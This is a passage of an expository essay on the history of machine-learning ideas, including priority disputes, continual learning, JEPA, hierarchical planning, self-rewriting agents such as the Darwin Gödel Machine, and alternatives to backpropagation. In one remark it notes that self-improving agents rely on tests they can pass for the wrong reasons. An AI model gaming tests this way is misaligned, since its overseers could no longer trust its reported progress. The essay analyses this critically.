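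All three methods train one model to imitate another, and a reader in 1991 could have applied that principle to other networks. Schmidhuber therefore has a strong claim to the general idea. The temperature, the aim of reducing the computation needed to use large models, and the name came later. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton with the term "knowledge distillation". However, the citations trace the 2015 method only to Caruana's group, so they don't show that the chunker contributed to it.

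### Adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an output such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image $x$ or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

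Two earlier designs by Schmidhuber also set networks against each other. In artificial curiosity (1990), a controller receives a reward when a model wrongly predicts the observation that follows an action. In predictability minimisation (1991), an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates each number from the others. The encoder is trained to make its numbers unpredictable. For example, an ideal code for eight equally likely inputs has three binary numbers, each equal to 1 half the time and independent of the other two.

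| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Artificial curiosity, 1990 | $\min_M \max_C \; \mathbb{E}\big[(M(a) - o)^2\big]$ |
| Predictability minimisation, 1991 | $\min_{\text{predictor}} \max_{\text{encoder}} \; \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_i - c_i)^2\big]$ |
| GAN, 2014 | $\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$ |

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $\hat c_i$ is the predictor's guess. In each case, one network raises the quantity that the other lowers. GANs reverse the direction because the discriminator maximises a measure of success instead of minimising an error.

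Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, explains how to turn curiosity into a GAN. Each trial consists of one action, which is an image, and the controller receives no input from outside. In a fixed share of trials, a real image replaces the controller's. The environment returns 1 if the image is in the training set and 0 otherwise. If half the images are real, the model's average error is

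$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - M(x))^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[M(G(z))^2\big]$$

Replacing the squared errors with logarithmic ones, $-\log M(x)$ and $-\log(1 - M(G(z)))$, gives the GAN objective multiplied by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The two methods would still differ slightly if the generator exactly copied a training image, because a GAN would label the copy as generated, whereas Schmidhuber's environment would return 1.

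The match is very close, but Schmidhuber assembled this special case in 2019, when he already knew what it had to reproduce. The 1990 controller looks for anything its model fails to predict. It learns to make realistic images only if someone designs an environment that rewards this.

Goodfellow and colleagues discuss neither of the older methods in the related work section of their June 2014 preprint. They do discuss one of them, predictability minimisation, in the conference version published that December. In the passage that Schmidhuber quotes, they argue that competition alone is enough to train a GAN, whereas predictability minimisation uses it only as an additional penalty on a network with some other task. They also deny that the older method is a minimax game, in which one side maximises what the other minimises.

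Schmidhuber replies that his group had trained such networks on images with no other task, and that their 1996 paper describes the two sides as pursuing opposite goals on essentially the same function. His argument is the stronger one, but he concedes that, to his knowledge, no paper on predictability minimisation mentioned generating new data, and several left out the decoder needed to do so.

The strongest case for the originality of the 2014 paper is that it made the contest into a method for generating data and worked out where the contest should end. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

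$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities of image $x$ under the real data and under the generator. If an image is three times as common in the real data, the discriminator should answer 3/4. The game's best outcome for the generator is to reproduce the data distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator can only answer 1/2. This result assumes unlimited network capacity. Goodfellow and his co-authors also found a practical fix for early training, when the discriminator easily rejects every generated image and the generator learns very little. The generator can instead maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which gives it a much stronger signal.

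Schmidhuber also credits a 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo with a version that transforms an input instead of random numbers. So the same game had appeared at least once between 1990 and 2014.

### Schmidhuber's claim for 1990 and 1991

These disputes are part of a much larger claim by Schmidhuber, who calls 1990–1991 his group's "miraculous year" and argues that it produced the foundations of generative AI. In June 2026 he restated the case in an essay with a preface by David Ha, his co-author on *World Models*. The machine-learning researcher Andreas Maier reviewed the essay in a newsletter written with AI support, and quotes Ha as saying that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems appeared within a few months in 1991 (akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, 2026).

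| Date | Work in Munich | What Schmidhuber traces to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Curiosity and paired recurrent networks | GANs and world models |
| March 1991 | Fast weights | Transformers |
| April 1991 | Chunker and automatiser | Pre-training and distillation |
| June 1991 | Hochreiter's thesis | The LSTM, highway networks and ResNet |

Some claims that an old idea came back are stronger than others. The March 1991 update is the same calculation as linear attention, apart from the details covered earlier, but the kind of transformer used in ChatGPT also needs the softmax. The chunker and GPT both learn to predict the next input before learning a specific task, but the chunker did this to shorten sequences for the network above it, and GPT has no such hierarchy.

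Schmidhuber sees residual learning as one line of development from Hochreiter's thesis through the LSTM and highway networks to ResNet. He describes ResNet as a highway network whose gates are always open, and adds that highway networks perform about as well on ImageNet. His description is exact if the gate on the carried signal and the gate on the layer's output are separate and both equal 1. In the usual highway network, the two gates sum to 1. Setting both to one half gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(x + H(x))$, which is ResNet's formula multiplied by one half.

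In their 2015 paper, Kaiming He and colleagues stressed that a highway gate can close and block the shortcut, whereas ResNet's shortcut always stays open. They also noted that highway networks had not become more accurate with more than 100 layers. On a collection of small photographs, ResNet's best error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. The highway networks in the comparison had errors of 7.54% with 19 layers and 8.80% with 32, although the deeper one had only about half as many weights. This is good evidence that removing the gates was a contribution, but it doesn't change who first published the additive path. Calling the highway paper "concurrent" also understates how much earlier it appeared, since it had been public for seven months. It remains unclear whether it influenced ResNet's design, because He's team could have read it after starting their own work.

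Maier largely accepts Schmidhuber's chronology and thinks researchers should cite the early work. He mainly objects that a sound idea in a technical report is very different from a system that works reliably at scale. The 2017 transformer, for example, combined scaled dot products, several attention heads, position signals, normalisation and a training recipe in a form that suited the available hardware. Goodfellow's formulation made adversarial training easy for others to reproduce on graphics processors. Modern distillation also depends on decades of work on data and optimisation. In Schmidhuber's defence, Maier points out that computing was vastly more expensive in 1991, so his group could not have run many of the demonstrations that now seem obvious. He endorses Schmidhuber's rule that inventors should get credit for an invention and popularisers for spreading it.

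### Priority and causal use

The rule settles priority (who published an idea first) but not causal use (whose work led to the version people adopted). The 1991 experts paper has a good claim to both for expert layers. For linear attention, the 1991 fast-weight paper has priority, but the 2020 version does not seem to derive from it.

For forecasts of AI progress, it matters mainly whether an early paper influenced the later work. The paper's date proves that someone could think of the idea at that time, but a paper nobody read doesn't bring a working version any closer. Researchers can also rediscover the idea without the paper once they have suitable hardware and a practical need for it.

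An old paper can still become useful after others have reinvented its main idea. In 2021, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber recognised linear attention as a fast-weight memory, which led them to add the delta rule. Most of Kimi K3's layers now use a refined version of that rule.

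## Old proposals for learning without forgetting

The delta rule lets Kimi K3 correct its memory as it processes text, but that memory resets with each new conversation, and the model's weights don't change. If a user spends a day teaching it how her company files invoices, it will be no better at the job the following week unless she gives it the instructions again. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and it is probably the gap between current systems and AGI that they name most often.

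### The missing ability and the workarounds

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2025 interview that current models lacked long-term memory, hierarchical planning and the ability to come up with new scientific conjectures. He still thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Andrej Karpathy was less optimistic in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He complained that one can't just tell an AI agent something and expect it to remember, and he expected this and other weaknesses to take about a decade to fix. Richard Sutton, whom Patel had interviewed a month earlier, wants a different kind of system, one that learns from the results of its actions throughout its life, with no separate training phase.

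The usual reply is that workarounds may be good enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued early in 2026 that broad training and long contexts might make continual learning unnecessary. A million-token context holds roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, which is more than most new employees read in their first week. An agent can also write notes and search them later, and developers can retrain the model every few months.

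Each workaround has limits. As Irie and Gershman point out, a transformer discards everything that falls outside its context window. Notes can record that a client prefers short emails, but they are poorly suited to the thousands of small adjustments that make somebody a good negotiator. Retraining teaches the model what the developer selects, which may not include one company's invoices. Still, developers have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. One set of weights can serve millions of people, and a model that changes every day would need new safety tests every day. The lack of continual learning in products is therefore only weak evidence that it is not yet technically feasible.

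*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 review, concludes that deep networks "almost completely lack" the ability to learn continually.

### McCloskey and Cohen's sums

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained an ordinary backpropagation network on the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. After the network had learned these thoroughly, they trained it on the corresponding 17 sums with a 2. Within five passes through the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After 15 passes it got none of them right.

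*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) compares this with an experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables such as "dax" with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded fairly gradually.

Even a network with two weights can forget. Suppose its output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and it is trained to return 10 for the input (1, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (5, 5). The network is then trained to return 2 for the input (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects this output, so training lowers it to 2 and leaves $w_2$ at 5. The network now returns 7 for the first input instead of 10.

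The network could represent both facts, because the weights (2, 8) fit them exactly. Gradient descent missed these weights because training on the second fact alone doesn't change $w_2$.

### Replay, two memories and protected weights

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the small network, alternating between the two facts leads to (2, 8). Replay requires keeping the old examples, but Anthony Robins found a partial substitute in 1995. Before training a network on something new, he fed it random inputs, recorded its outputs, and used these pairs in place of the original data.

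Other researchers tried to make old and new items use different hidden units. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a 1993 conference paper, describes a method in which a second network pushes the hidden activations for successive items apart. This greatly reduced forgetting, but separating items also makes it harder for a network to apply its knowledge of "cat" to "dog", which depends on the overlap between them. The same paper discusses first training the network on many items of the same type. That idea has held up well. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues at Google found that large pre-trained image models forget much less than small ones.

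James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the brain has complementary learning systems that combine replay with separation. In their theory, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, using patterns that overlap little. It then replays these experiences to the neocortex, for example during sleep, and the neocortex learns slowly from old and new ones together. They illustrated the effect of mixing old and new using a small network that had already learned facts about several plants and animals. When they taught it only about penguins, it learned quickly but made mistakes about the other animals. When they mixed penguins with the earlier facts, it learned more slowly and forgot very little.

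A later method needs no old examples. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change weights that matter for an old task. If $\theta_i$ are the weights and $\theta_i^*$ their values after the old task, training on the new task minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

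The importance $F_i$ measures how strongly a small change in weight $i$ affects the network's predictions on the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection. In the two-weight network, both importances are 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and a new-task loss of half the squared error, $w_1$ stops at 3.5 instead of 2. The new input then returns 3.5 and the old one 8.5, so each answer is off by 1.5. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the way raising $w_2$ would make up for lowering $w_1$. It works better in large networks, where a new task can often use weights that mattered little for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. It retained several of them but scored lower overall than ten networks each trained on a single game.

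Replay has progressed further than the other remedies. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in 2022, it mixed in some of the original training text to limit the loss of earlier abilities. Replay helped produce a deployed model, though the learning took place before release.

### Layers that train as they read

Test-time training applies gradient descent inside a layer while the model is in use. Yu Sun and colleagues gave the method its current form in 2024. In place of a recurrent state, their layer holds a small inner network $f_W$. For each token, the model computes a key $k$ and a value $v$ and adjusts the inner network's weights to reduce its error:

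$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\,|f_{W_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t|^2$$

If the inner network is a single matrix, this is the delta rule, so Kimi K3 already uses the simplest version. A two-layer inner network can store more complicated relationships. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues roughly matched transformers and Mamba on average prediction. Their models kept improving with longer contexts up to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba stopped improving at about 16,000. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues scaled a related method to 3 billion parameters. It gained as much from long contexts as full attention and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens, but it was far worse at finding an item hidden in the context.

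Titans, which a Google team under Ali Behrouz presented at the beginning of 2025, adds momentum and a forget gate $\alpha_t$:

$$m_t = \beta_t m_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell_t, \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t) W_{t-1} + m_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the inner network's error on the current token. A surprising token produces a large gradient, and momentum spreads its effect over the following steps. If $\beta_t$ is 0.5 and a token causes a change of 8, the next two steps add 4 and 2 even if their tokens are unsurprising. The largest model in the original tests had 760 million parameters, and Behrouz's team reported good retrieval from texts of more than 2 million tokens.

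Both methods work at moderate size, but neither set of experiments tested continual learning as Karpathy and Sutton mean it. The inner network normally returns to the same starting weights for each new text. Saving the updated weights would be easy, but the network would then have to learn from months of unrelated material without forgetting, and these experiments don't show that it could.

### Hope and its slower memories

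Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare current language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. In a transformer, attention adapts to every token, while the feed-forward layers stay fixed after training. Their model, Hope, has components that adapt at rates between these two.

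Hope begins with a Titans-style memory that also learns, while reading, how to compute its own keys, values and learning rates. Its output passes through a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every 512 tokens and the next every 2,048. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but also forget quickly. A slower block may still hold what a faster one has lost, so the model can partly recover it.

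This resembles the two-speed memory proposed in 1995, except that Hope has no counterpart to sleep. Behrouz and colleagues distinguish the brain's immediate strengthening of new memories from its later replay of them. They describe the replay as at least as important, but they model only the immediate stage.

They tested continual learning by converting the feed-forward layers of Llama 3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, into blocks of this kind and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned to sort text into categories that were added over time, such as 77 kinds of request to a bank. They were more accurate than models trained with elastic weight consolidation and ordinary Llama models with the examples in their context. In another test, models learned to translate from two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang. With the ordinary approach, a model that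 learned one language after the other lost most of what it had learned from its context. A version of Hope with three additional memory levels did almost as well as the ordinary approach had done on each language separately.

Behrouz and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average on eight language and reasoning tests |
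|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4 |
| DeltaNet | 18.62 | 51.4 |
| Test-time training | 18.42 | 55.6 |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0 |

Removing the chain of slower blocks lowered Hope's average on reasoning tests by only 0.8 points, so most of its lead on these tests comes from other parts of the design. Like most models with fixed-size memories, Hope is weaker than the transformer at extracting facts from documents. It scored 41.9 on one such test, and the transformer scored 67.3.

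After fine-tuning, Hope still answered questions about texts of 10 million tokens, while the large models in the comparison failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000. Those large models included GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence against relying on long contexts.

These are the most relevant results so far, because the models had to learn things in succession. However, they come from the developers themselves, and learning two languages is much less than learning over a year of work. Behrouz and colleagues state that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved", since a network of limited size must discard something to make room. (Replay was enough in the two-weight example because the network had room. It would not help a full network.) Google doesn't publish the full designs of its leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them uses Hope.

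### Fast-weight attention and growing networks

Fast-weight memories usually store each token's value under that token's own key. Falcon, the method in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026), stores it under the previous token's key instead, so a repeated name can retrieve whatever followed it last time. Falcon also divides each update by the squared length of the key, so that long keys don't cause oversized changes. Some versions learn from a short window of recent key-value pairs at every step, which is a small-scale form of replay.

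The language models had about 130 million parameters. On held-out web text, the best version of Falcon had a perplexity of 17.10, compared with 17.32 for Gated DeltaNet and 17.38 for a transformer. On Wikipedia text, Gated DeltaNet had a lower perplexity than Falcon, 30.99 compared with 33.00. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to add numbers of up to 32 digits and tested them on 33 to 48 digits. A version of Falcon with the sliding window averaged 87.2%, and the transformer 65.8%, but the Falcon version with the best perplexity scored only 68.8%. The main experiments show that Falcon's short-term memory is competitive in small models, but despite the paper's title, they don't teach a model one task after another.

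A network cannot overwrite what it has learned if it never reuses its storage. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) build on an observation by Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber that a trained layer is equivalent to linear attention over its training examples. They keep the examples as separate key–value pairs and replace the linear attention with a sharper kind, so training adds pairs instead of changing a fixed set of weights. They needed new learning rules because adding a pair to an ordinary softmax abruptly changes the attention weight of every other pair.

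The experiments so far cover only toy tasks, an artificial regression problem and two collections of tiny photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After one pass through CIFAR-10, an image transformer with growing layers classified 54.4% of test images correctly, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary version. However, that pass adds 50,000 pairs to each growing layer, and a language model trained the same way on a trillion tokens would need a trillion pairs per layer. A hybrid that adds a pair only when an input differs enough from the stored ones kept most of the accuracy at a fraction of the size. Schlegel and colleagues mention continual learning only as a possible use. The network would keep its old pairs, but new ones could still outweigh them, so it might fail to retrieve what it had stored.

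### What would count as a revival

A good score on a very long text would not show that a model can learn without forgetting, since it may forget everything when the text ends. A store of past answers would not show this either. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) applies Hope's idea of memories that update at different speeds to a cache outside the language model. If a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one, the system reuses the stored response, which it could do for 47.7% of lookups in a test with 310 prompts. This saves computation, but the model learns no new skill.

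A convincing test would give two copies of a strong model the same job for several months. One would update its weights as it worked, while the other would stay frozen but have a searchable file of notes and the same computing budget. The learning copy would have to become clearly better at the job than the frozen one, without getting worse at anything else. If independent groups confirmed this and several laboratories then deployed the method, learning without forgetting would have been revived. If the frozen copy did equally well, Amodei's reply would be right for that kind of work.

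Such a system would clearly follow the 1995 theory. During the day, the model would record its experiences in a fast memory, and overnight it would train its slow weights on a mixture of those records and older examples. Engineers could build a crude version from existing parts. Deciding which experiences the model should learn from is harder, because users' mistakes and deliberate attempts to manipulate the model would also affect its weights.

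## Other dormant ideas proposed as missing pieces

Researchers have proposed several ideas besides continual learning as missing parts of AGI, all of them at least twenty years old. Yann LeCun wants systems to predict abstract descriptions of what they see, and Richard Sutton wants agents that plan in larger steps. Others want to let programs rewrite their own code or to replace backpropagation.

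### Predicting representations instead of pixels

In 1993 Jane Bromley, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories built a network that detected forged signatures. They called it "Siamese" because it consisted of two subnetworks with identical weights, each of which turned one signature into a vector. Training pulled the two vectors together if both signatures were genuine and pushed them apart if one was a forgery, without requiring the network to redraw either signature.

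LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, dates from 2022 and adds a prediction. An encoder $E$ turns two observations $x$ and $y$ into vectors, and a predictor $P$ estimates the second vector from the first:

$$\text{error} = \big|\,P(E(x), a) - E(y)\,\big|$$

Here $a$ describes what connects the two observations, such as a robot's action. LeCun objects to predicting pixels because many of them are unpredictable. In a September 2026 keynote, reproduced in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he gave the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. An encoder can leave out such details. He advised his audience to give up generative models and language models. Investors have put $1.03 billion into his company AMI Labs, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather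 Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. By his estimate, a child's eyes send the brain about $10^{14}$ bytes in four years, roughly as much as all the public text on the internet. The argument is weak because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to reason.

The error formula has a loophole. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the prediction is always right and the vectors are useless, a failure that *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls representation collapse. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Daniel Prelinger dealt with the same problem in 1992. They trained a network to minimise

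$$\varepsilon M + (1 - \varepsilon) D$$

where $M$ measures how far its output is from another network's prediction of it, and $D$ is large when different inputs get similar outputs. Schmidhuber considers JEPA essentially identical to this system. The objectives are very similar, but the 1992 work did not use the predictions to choose actions. Designers of JEPAs are still looking for the best way to prevent collapse. *LeWorldModel* (2026) attributes the unstable training of an earlier model to an objective with seven separate terms. *LeJEPA* (2025) proposes a simpler objective derived from theory and reports stable training with 1.8 billion parameters.

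Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the approach on robot arms. They trained an encoder with a billion parameters on over a million hours of video, froze it, and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To act, the robot receives a picture of the goal. Software samples 800 possible actions, predicts the vector that each would lead to, and samples again around the actions whose predictions come closest to the goal's vector. After ten rounds the robot makes one move, and the search starts again. The comparison model, Octo, imitates recorded robot movements. These are the average success rates in two laboratories, with ten attempts at each task per laboratory:

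| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator. It took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's claim that generating images is a wasteful way to plan. However, V-JEPA 2 needed two pictures of intermediate steps for each pick-and-place task, and the team had to try several camera positions to find one that worked.

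The encoder may also discard information that matters later, and planning can't recover it. Dreamer learned mostly by reconstructing its observations, which is evidence that predicting details can be useful. JEPA's successes in planning so far are on short physical tasks. Neither these nor Dreamer's successes in games show that a language model would need such a component.

### Planning in larger steps

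The intermediate pictures were necessary because long plans are hard to search for. With four possible moves at each of 60 steps, there are $4^{60}$, or about $10^{36}$, possible plans. Choosing among four skills that each last ten steps leaves only $4^6 = 4{,}096$.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a version of this in 1993. In their feudal learning, a manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards it for completing them, even if the overall plan fails. They tested it on a small maze. In 1999 Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave extended actions a general definition. Their "option" consists of the states where it can start, a rule for choosing moves, and a condition for stopping. "Walk to the door" can start anywhere in a room and stops at the door. If option $o$ takes $k$ steps from state $s$ to state $s'$ and collects discounted reward $r$ on the way, its value is

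$$r + \gamma^k V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated future reward from $s'$. This is the Dyna update with a jump of $k$ steps. In the earlier corridor example, an option running from A to the goal gives A its correct value of 0.81 in one update.

In Sutton's current programme, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), the agent would invent its own options. It would pick out features of its experience, set itself the task of reaching the most useful ones, learn an option for each, and learn to predict each option's results so that it could plan with them. Sutton presented OaK in 2025 as a vision. The whole design has not had a large test because it needs networks that keep learning reliably and a good way to invent new features, and neither exists yet.

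The closest recent evidence comes from robot experiments. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a higher planning level to a model with V-JEPA 2's architecture. Given only a picture of the end goal, the two-level planner succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place attempts with a cup and 60% with a box, while the single-level planner always failed. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several predictors, each predicting further ahead than the last and ignoring more fast-changing detail, but it has not yet controlled a physical robot.

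These results are good evidence that larger steps help. But H-JEPA's designers fixed the length of the steps in advance, so it doesn't solve the problem that has held options back since 1999, finding useful ones automatically. Language models may avoid that problem because they learn large steps, such as "book the flight", from text in which people have already divided up tasks.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

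Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its goal. It searches for a proof that changing its code in some way would yield more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change, which may affect any part of the program, including the proof search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that implementing the idea was not feasible until capable language-model agents became available.

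Those agents made it practical by dropping the proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that nobody can prove in advance whether, for example, an additional tool will help a coding agent. Their system tests each change instead. It starts with one agent, made up of a language model and a small Python program that gives the model its instructions and tools. It then repeats four steps:

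1. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the agent read the logs of its own test runs and propose an improvement.
3. Have it make that change to its own Python code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and archive it if it can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made the same improvements, such as more precise file editing and choosing the best of several attempts.

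Picking the highest scorer out of dozens of agents exaggerates the gain. But the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never been tested on, so most of the improvement was probably real. Progress also slowed early when the first agent made all the changes, which suggests that better agents were better at improving agents.

The main objection is that the language model did the difficult work, and the system could change neither that model nor the procedure for choosing which agents to develop. The 2003 paper supplied the system's goal, but almost everything that made the system work came from elsewhere. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its descendants' success instead of its own score, but its designers chose that rule too. Both systems give up the guarantee that was the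 point of the 2003 design, because they rely on tests that an agent can pass for the wrong reasons.

### Learning without backpropagation

Backpropagation sends exact error signals backwards through a network, which real neurons don't appear to do. In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a method for training the Boltzmann machine that needs only local information. The machine's units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. If $s_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the weight between two units changes by

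$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{free}}$$

The first average is how often both units are on together while the network is shown data, and the second is how often both are on together when it runs freely. If the first is 60% and the second is 40%, the connection between the units gets stronger. Measuring these averages requires running the network until it settles, which takes far too long in large networks.

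Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed predictive coding as a model of the visual cortex in 1999. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and only the prediction errors travel upwards. Each connection adjusts to the activity and errors at its two ends. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive-coding networks with more than 100 layers, though only on simple image classification.

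Hinton's own recent proposal is the forward-forward algorithm of 2022. Each layer learns separately to produce large activations for real data and small ones for fake data. With activations $y_j$ and a threshold $\theta$, the layer's estimate that its input is real is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_j y_j^2 - \theta\Big)$$

On handwritten digits, the method did about as well as backpropagation, with an error rate of around 1.4%. On small colour photographs, its best error rate was 41%, compared with 37% for backpropagation. Hinton wrote that it was unlikely to replace backpropagation where electricity is not a constraint. He wanted to use it on very efficient analogue chips. Nobody can calculate the derivatives that backpropagation requires on these chips, because their exact behaviour is unknown.

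This family of methods has the weakest case of the five for being a missing piece of AGI. None of these methods has come close to training a competitive language model, and resembling the brain isn't evidence that a method is necessary. Hinton himself said in 2023 that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

### Evolution strategies

In Berlin in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel, changed its angles at random, and kept the changes that reduced drag. The modern version of their method, which *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) sets out, makes $N$ copies of a network and adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_n$ to the weights of each. It then combines the noise according to how well the copies did:

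$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat r_n\, \epsilon_n$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\hat r_n$ is copy $n$'s reward, rescaled so that the rewards average zero. Suppose there is one weight, currently 2, and the best value is 3. Two copies use 2.1 and 1.9, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ their noise values are +1 and −1. The copy at 2.1 earns a higher reward, so the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. Both terms in the sum are then +1, and the weight rises by $\alpha$.

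In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They report that the method competes with reinforcement learning, which is usually used for this stage. Most researchers had assumed that it could not work for large models. In a network with a billion weights, 30 random directions together capture only about 0.02% of the length of the gradient. One plausible explanation for the result is that a pre-trained model needs only a slight adjustment, which many different directions can provide. *Beyond the Best Guess* examines whether evolved models have another advantage, solving a wider range of problems when they get several attempts at each.

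Evolution strategies need only a score, so they suit tasks where the result is easy to judge but the steps are not. They are a poor fit for the first and longest stage of training, where backpropagation uses the exact error on every token to correct each weight. An evolution strategy would reduce a whole run of the model to one number. Qiu and colleagues propose the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning, a much more modest claim than LeCun's or Sutton's.

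### Ideas that had their chance

Deep belief networks are the most successful of the many ideas that were properly tested but did not become dominant. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced them in 2006 as stacks of simplified Boltzmann machines, which they trained one layer at a time. Their network misclassified 1.25% of handwritten digits, a lower error rate than the leading methods of the time achieved, and helped revive interest in deep networks. Within about six years, larger labelled datasets, better starting weights and simpler activation functions let ordinary backpropagation train deep networks from scratch, which made layer-by-layer training unnecessary.

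DeepMind backed Neural Turing Machines and in 2016 published an improved version in *Nature* that could plan routes on a map of the London Underground. But these networks were difficult to train, and they were slow because they ran step by step. The transformer kept the lookup by content but dropped the writable memory.

Hinton's capsule networks of 2017 group neurons so that each group, or capsule, outputs a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and angle. When the capsules for a nose and a mouth predict the same position for a face, they send their output to the higher capsule that represents the face. The network's error rate was only 0.25% on handwritten digits, but it was 10.6% on small colour photographs, compared with around 3% for the best ordinary networks at the time. In 2019 Paul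 Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that capsules also ran inefficiently on existing chips and software, so hardware may partly explain their failure.

These three ideas had famous advocates and plenty of computing power, unlike the 1991 work on fast weights, so their failures are more informative than its long neglect. These failures also show that good results on digit recognition and the inventor's reputation are poor predictors of what will work at scale. Hinton, for example, was behind both capsules, which failed, and learned word vectors, which succeeded.

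### A workspace that nobody built in

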